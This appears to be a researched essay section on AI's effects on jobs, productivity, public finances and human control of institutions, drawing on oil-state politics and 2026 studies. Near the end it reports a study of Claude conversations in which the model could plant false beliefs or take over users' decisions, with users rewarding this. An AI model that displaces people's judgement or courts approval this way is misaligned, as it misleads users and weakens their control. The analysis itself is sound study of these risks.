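Studies inside firms can observe who uses AI and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

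The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by the end of the study. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among co-workers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46 per cent gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, though the 18 per cent estimate wasn't statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that both are too low because they miss gains that build up with practice. Even so, AI probably caused much less than the full doubling.

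The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools. Its monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The gains came mostly in newer code. In code from before 2022, the increase was only 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

The extra code then had to go through review. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Much like the insurer in the earlier example, the company shifted review from people towards AI. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but some faults take years to appear.

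A similar gap exists between code and finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent but releases of new software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how a bottleneck could produce these numbers. Suppose that coding takes up a share *x* of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before:

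new releases ÷ old releases = 1 ÷ (1 − *x* + *x* ÷ 2.8)

This equals 1.3 if *x* is about 0.36. Even if coding took no time, releases would then rise by only 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to publish it. Some of the extra code may also have been of little use, in which case the gap is weaker evidence of bottlenecks. The lack of extra downloads suggests that demand for new software is another limit.

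A bottleneck benefits workers while it lasts, but it may not last long. At the company that He and colleagues describe, human review was the obvious bottleneck, and within a year the company had moved much of that work to machines.

### Adoption and the national figures

Firms are adopting AI quickly from a low base. In September 2023 only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods and services, according to Employ America's *Don’t blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. The Bureau later widened its question to cover any business function, so later figures aren't directly comparable. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months in which the question didn't change. The share is higher in surveys of workers,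 at nearly half, because large firms adopt AI more and employees often use it without any company plan.

Unemployment is low, at 4.1 per cent for all workers and 5.7 per cent for recent graduates in June 2026, according to New York Fed figures cited in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Productivity has not risen unusually fast. Output per hour in American business outside farming was about 2 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, close to the average annual increase since the Second World War.

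The labour share looks worse for workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent for the same quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947 and down from an average of about 64 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be the main cause.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that by 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale had found neither a fall in the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI nor a rise in the share of unemployed people who came from those jobs. Both changes would be expected if AI were destroying those jobs.

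That is compatible with a real problem for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those in the exposed groups comes to about 1 per cent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in a national average.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found little effect on either, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than about 2 per cent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn't Boosting the Economy*, Humlum acknowledges that users were generally younger, less experienced and high achieving, and that women used chatbots less than men. Official records help account for these differences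 by letting researchers follow the same people over time instead of only comparing users with everyone else.

The Danish study is better evidence about chatbots than any comparison of occupations. But its results stop at the end of 2024, before most firms had agents that could work for hours unaided. It also can't easily detect jobs that firms never advertised, which is the change the American payroll records show.

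### Two readings of the same labour market

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) starts with radiologists. Ten years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet hospitals are short of radiologists, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain the results and take responsibility for the reports.

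Luis Garicano, an economist whose work the article draws on, calls such a job a strong bundle. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he argues that the effect of AI depends on how cheaply a firm can separate one task from the others. If separation is expensive, the person keeps the job and AI helps with it. If it is cheap, the bundle is weak, so AI takes over the task and labour loses income. Radiology is only one occupation, and growing patient numbers would have helped its workers anyway, but it shows that years of progress on a central task needn't reduce employment.

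Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, describes what looks like a weak bundle in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). The council has about 35 staff, and he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did when he ran it. He worked there as a junior under President Clinton, analysing data and drafting reports and speeches, and he thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that job if senior people directed it. He doesn't think AI could do the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress.

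In his account, a job is vulnerable if someone can do it alone at a computer and email the result, whatever their seniority. He expects some experienced economists at the council to be easier to replace than junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, because the junior staff spend much of their time building coalitions.

Furman knows the work well, but nobody has tried running the council with ten people, and he admits that his essay contains almost no data. His estimate is also about the council's past work, and staff with better tools might give the president more or better advice instead of the same advice from fewer people. The council would keep all 35 only if the White House could use about three and a half times as much advice, which seems unlikely given how little time a president has. Another difficulty is that Furman learned to be a chair partly by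 doing the junior work he thinks AI could take over.

Both readings can be right, because jobs differ in how easily firms can split them. We can't infer from stable employment which kind of job is more common. If most jobs are strong bundles, meaning they are hard to split, people keep working because firms still need them. But everyone also keeps working in Korinek and Suh's model, because automation affects wages instead, which rise before they fall. An economy halfway through the transition they model could have full employment and good pay. Slow adoption is a third reason for the stable figures, since most firms still report no use of AI.

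A large rise in unemployment would be informative, but the lack of one so far offers little reassurance. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* likewise treats current findings as weak signals about the future.

### Figures that would separate the two readings

If AI is displacing human work, the labour share of income should fall before wages do. In Korinek and Suh's model, it falls even while wages are still rising, whereas it should hold up if human work remains the bottleneck. The national labour share is a crude test because it was falling long before ChatGPT. A better test would compare industries that use AI heavily with similar industries that use it little. If the labour share fell much faster in the first group for several years, that would strongly support the displacement models.

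The second figure is pay for work exposed to AI relative to the cost of using AI to do it. That cost has to include checking the output as well as compute, or AI will look cheaper than it is. Suppose an analyst is paid $400 to write a market report, and AI can produce an equally good one for $20 of compute and $80 of checking. If firms go on paying analysts $400, either the analysts provide something that isn't in the report or the firms are slow to change. If pay for new analysts falls towards $100 per report, the cost of AI is setting their pay, as Restrepo expects.

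The company in the study by He and colleagues knew how much it spent on Claude Code for each developer, so firms can supply half of this comparison. Researchers would also need to know what the spending replaced. Pay may be slow to respond in any case, because employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff. They may stop hiring first, which is the pattern in the payroll records for young people.

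New occupations are harder to count. American statisticians revise their official list of occupations only about once a decade, most recently in 2018, so researchers have to look for new titles in job advertisements. They should also record how many people hold the new jobs, what the jobs pay and how soon AI can do them. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, which is a reason not to read too much into a shortage of new jobs in the first few years. A shortage that lasted a decade would be much harder for optimists to explain.

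The last figure is how many displaced workers find another job, and at what pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys displaced workers about this every two years. If people who lose jobs exposed to AI soon earn as much elsewhere, the economy is creating enough other work for them. If they take longer to find work and accept larger pay cuts with each survey, more people are probably competing for the remaining human work, even if nearly everyone is employed.

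That survey leaves out people who were never hired, the group that AI seems most likely to have affected so far. Researchers would have to follow the graduates of 2023 to 2026 into their thirties and compare their pay with that of earlier graduates. If the recent graduates catch up, AI or remote work will have delayed their careers. If they don't, and the graduates after them do even worse, it will be much harder to blame a temporary slump in hiring.

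## Evidence on whether people can keep control of institutions

Oil-funded governments are the nearest thing to a test of the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Such a government still needs soldiers and clerks, but a small workforce can pump enough oil to pay for the state, so it can do without most other people's taxes. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, oil-funded governments should treat their citizens worse than tax-funded ones do.

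### Oil income and AI income

Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" if it gets much of its revenue from rents, such as oil profits, instead of from taxing its people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put most governments in this position. Governments now build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did the work, governments would collect their money from AI companies, and spending on schools would no longer raise tax revenue. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells.

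The loss of tax revenue follows fairly directly from a falling labour share. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. Suppose ε is 1. If capital receives 40 per cent of income, the limit is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 per cent of national income. If capital receives 90 per cent, the limit is about 9 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 1 per cent. A government in that position would have to tax something else, and AI companies would be the obvious choice.

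It is less clear that the government would then neglect its people. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine are more careful, and quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

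Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats spend oil money on the public when they fear a revolt. People can therefore matter to a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as they can threaten it. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat. That is plausible, but it is a claim about future weapons, so studying the oil states can't confirm it.

### Whether oil harms democracy

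*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the political side of the argument on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the state's oil exports five years earlier, as a share of national income. He controlled for factors including average income, religion and the state's earlier score. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports were nearly half of national income, scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

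Ross found no such harm from exports of food and other crops. Farming employs many people and leaves governments little rent, so this result fits the idea that governments give power to people whose work they need. His tests of how oil causes harm are less conclusive, because they left most of the effect unexplained. The oil effect shrank by 17 per cent when he allowed for how much governments relied on ordinary taxes, by 7 per cent when he allowed for government spending, and by 6 per cent when he allowed for military spending.

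Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to comparing countries that have oil with countries that don't, because they differ in many other ways. Bad government may also make a country depend on oil, because it discourages investment in anything else. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. Of 53 states that relied on such resources, they counted only eight that might have suffered from them.

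Ross then reanalysed their data with a colleague in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014). Andersen and Ross point out that most of those two centuries are uninformative, since no country produced as much as $100 of oil a person before 1918. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with oil. Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in the count of 53 states. Most of those states did become more democratic, but states without oil moved much further towards democracy in the same period.

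That reply is convincing about the period since 1980, though it hasn't ended the dispute. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect. Ross has narrowed his claim. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), he writes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence for this is fairly good, but the evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Whether it does so is the more relevant question for most of the countries where AI is spreading fastest.

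### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and remained a democracy. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service and a free press, before it discovered its large oil fields in the late 1960s. It saved much of the oil revenue in a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen.

This fits Ross's results. In his model, a new oil field that exports $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He saw no harm from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. These countries were rich and had well-established institutions when they found their oil, or at least when it became a large source of public money, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or institutions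 protected them.

Norway is a weaker test of the argument about AI, because its government still needs Norwegians. In 1995 fuel exports were about 13 per cent of Norway's national income, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue, and most of the rest comes from people who work and spend. Norwegians also staff the courts, the police and the army. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share out a large income that few of its citizens earned, but it doesn't show whether the sharing would continue if that income were nearly all the country had and machines ran the ministries.

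### Owning the machines

People who lost their wages might keep their income, and some influence, by owning capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would probably make the future extremely unequal. Today, the return on machines falls as they multiply, because workers become scarce relative to machines. Full automation would remove that limit on accumulating capital. Nobody could catch up with the rich by working, so inheritance would matter far more.

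Small differences in returns would then become large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and reinvest everything. One earns 8 per cent a year because it can buy into private AI companies, and the other earns 6 per cent on the stock market. After a century the first family has about six and a half times as much as the second.

One reply is that people with a small share of an enormous economy could still be rich. Suppose AI makes the world economy a hundred times larger than today's roughly $110 trillion a year, and all the income goes to owners of capital. If the poorer half of humanity owned 2 per cent of that capital, they would receive $220 trillion a year, an average of about $55,000 each. This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, except for people who own no capital, but not to the fear of losing influence, because the other half would still own 98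 per cent and decide what the economy produced.

The reply also assumes that property rights survive. British aristocrats kept their estates for centuries after kings stopped needing them to supply knights, so property can outlast its owners' usefulness. But for most of that time they also sat in Parliament and helped write the laws. After their power there declined, inheritance taxes helped break up many of the estates. Small shareholders in an AI economy would likewise need a government willing to protect them from larger shareholders.

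Governments could also spread ownership more widely. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, and use it to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes that technology firms pay into a fund to support workers and infrastructure. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute gains from owning AI. Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, which makes such measures easier to enact than most regulation, but in July 2026 all three were still proposals.

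### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose to tax the use of AI instead of its ownership. Their token tax is a surcharge on the tokens a model processes, collected at the point of sale. With a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $20 for tokens would owe the government $2. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so countries without AI companies of their own would also receive some. Because a company could under-report its tokens, the cloud provider that runs the model would check the count.

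Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. But this exempts most of the AI use that threatens jobs. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with a model would be buying tokens as a business, and would presumably pay nothing. The tax might raise useful revenue from people who chat with AI at home, but it would do little to remove the tax advantage firms get from replacing workers, which is one of the reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing automation.

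*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain, suggests that other taxes would also miss the main source of profit. A robot tax falls on machines that many firms can supply, so competition keeps the profits on them low. The lasting profits go to the owners of the AI software, through licence fees that British firms can deduct from their taxable profits. The paper therefore favours a levy on AI revenue, with a robot tax as a supplement. The alternative is to encourage competition between AI developers, which would lower prices for consumers but leave less profit to tax.

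Oil began to protect dictators when governments, rather than foreign companies, collected the profits. A government that lived on any of these AI taxes would be in a similar position, and it would have more reason to please AI companies than to please voters. Irwin and colleagues recognise this danger and want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early. But a later government could repeal the tax, and it would face less resistance if citizens could no longer put pressure on it by refusing to work.

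### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences says he thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people would do about it. He observes that every feedback loop in Kulveit and his co-authors' account makes matters worse. For example, losing control over the economy weakens control over the state, which further weakens control over the economy. In real societies, he argues, people notice such changes, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s.

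He expects AI to set people whose livelihoods depend on it against people who have lost work or independence because of it. The outcome could differ between the United States, Europe and China, whose institutions have different histories. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how it develops. This could happen before any machine surpasses people, and might even prevent machines from doing so.

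The criticism identifies a real gap in the argument, but the historical cases are discouraging because the machine-breakers lost. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people might lose influence gradually for a long time before any revolt began. His argument makes the future harder to predict, but it does not show that people are unlikely to lose influence.

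Jedlička also mentions the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which writers stopped work for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios needed scripts, so the strike supports Kulveit and his co-authors' view of where people's power comes from. Opponents of American data centres got projects cancelled in early 2026, which is better evidence against that view. They won through local politics, even though the developers hardly needed their labour. However, a company that loses one site can often build on another.

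### What the responses of 2026 require

The most prominent warning came on 13 July 2026, when more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The Associated Press reports that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too. The signatories warn of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. They call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people, but don't specify any (quoted in Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but considered it too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow.

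The statement is not binding, and neither is *Pacing the Frontier*, another open letter of 2026, which concerns the speed of AI development. In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is different because it legally restricts employers. It keeps a person involved in one kind of decision, but it doesn't stop a firm from replacing the worker with AI. Its value will also depend on how carefully that person reviews each case, since a manager who approves each dismissal after ten seconds' thought may satisfy the law without exercising real judgement.

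Some of the other binding rules concern electricity. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. These rules protect household budgets and are evidence that states can still impose costs on AI companies, but they don't address who makes decisions inside firms and governments.

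This record gives Jedlička some support, since people began to organise before AI had caused any broad loss of jobs. It also fits the more pessimistic view, because the measures with legal force are local and narrow, while those that address the whole problem depend on goodwill. A year is too short to decide between the two views, since parliaments took decades to regulate factories.

### People who hand over their judgement

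A few researchers have begun to measure disempowerment directly, starting with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The tool looked for conversations in which Claude could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or make decisions for them that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Some later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me".

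Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But if chatbots held 500 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 250,000 cases daily. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

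Their most worrying finding is that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models to win approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The finding is better evidence than Hendrycks's own example of chess programs for his claim that the market can favour harmful traits, though people may also like being told what to do.

The study measures potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which had the data. It also provides little evidence about institutions, since letting Claude write a love letter doesn't reduce a person's political influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two are connected because people will do important work together with AI before it replaces them. If people defer to it too readily, they argue, an institution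 could drift away from human values while people still appeared to run it.

Testing that would require data from workplaces. One simple measure is the share of decisions a person reviews, which fell at the software company He and colleagues studied. But counting reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers think for themselves. To test this, researchers could, for example, plant errors in an AI system's recommendations to benefits officers and count how many the officers catch. If they caught 60 of 100 errors one year and 20 of 100 three years later, human control would have weakened even though an officer still signed every decision.

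### Observations that would separate the views

Public finances would provide one test of the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift towards the pattern of oil states, where one industry pays for much of the government. The shift alone would show only that AI companies were profitable. Researchers would also have to check whether governments that came to depend on AI revenue spent less on schools and health care, or restricted protest more, than similar governments that didn't. If the dependent governments treated their citizens as well as the others did for a decade or two, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

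Political conflicts would also provide evidence. Nearly everyone in the debate expects workers whom AI can easily replace to win fewer strikes, but they disagree about whether those workers can still win through elections and courts. If the workers obtained laws that imposed real costs on AI companies, and officials enforced them, Jedlička's pushback would be working without the threat of a strike. If they won votes but officials did not enforce the laws, Kulveit and his co-authors would have their best evidence so far.

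Attempts to reverse automation would be especially informative. Sooner or later a government or a large firm will probably decide that it has handed too much to AI and try to give some decisions back to people. Researchers should record how long this takes, what it costs, who tries to prevent it, and whether enough people still know how to do the work. An agency that could restore human caseworkers within a year would still be under human control in the sense that matters most, but not if it had only the legal power to restore them and could no longer find anyone able to do the job.
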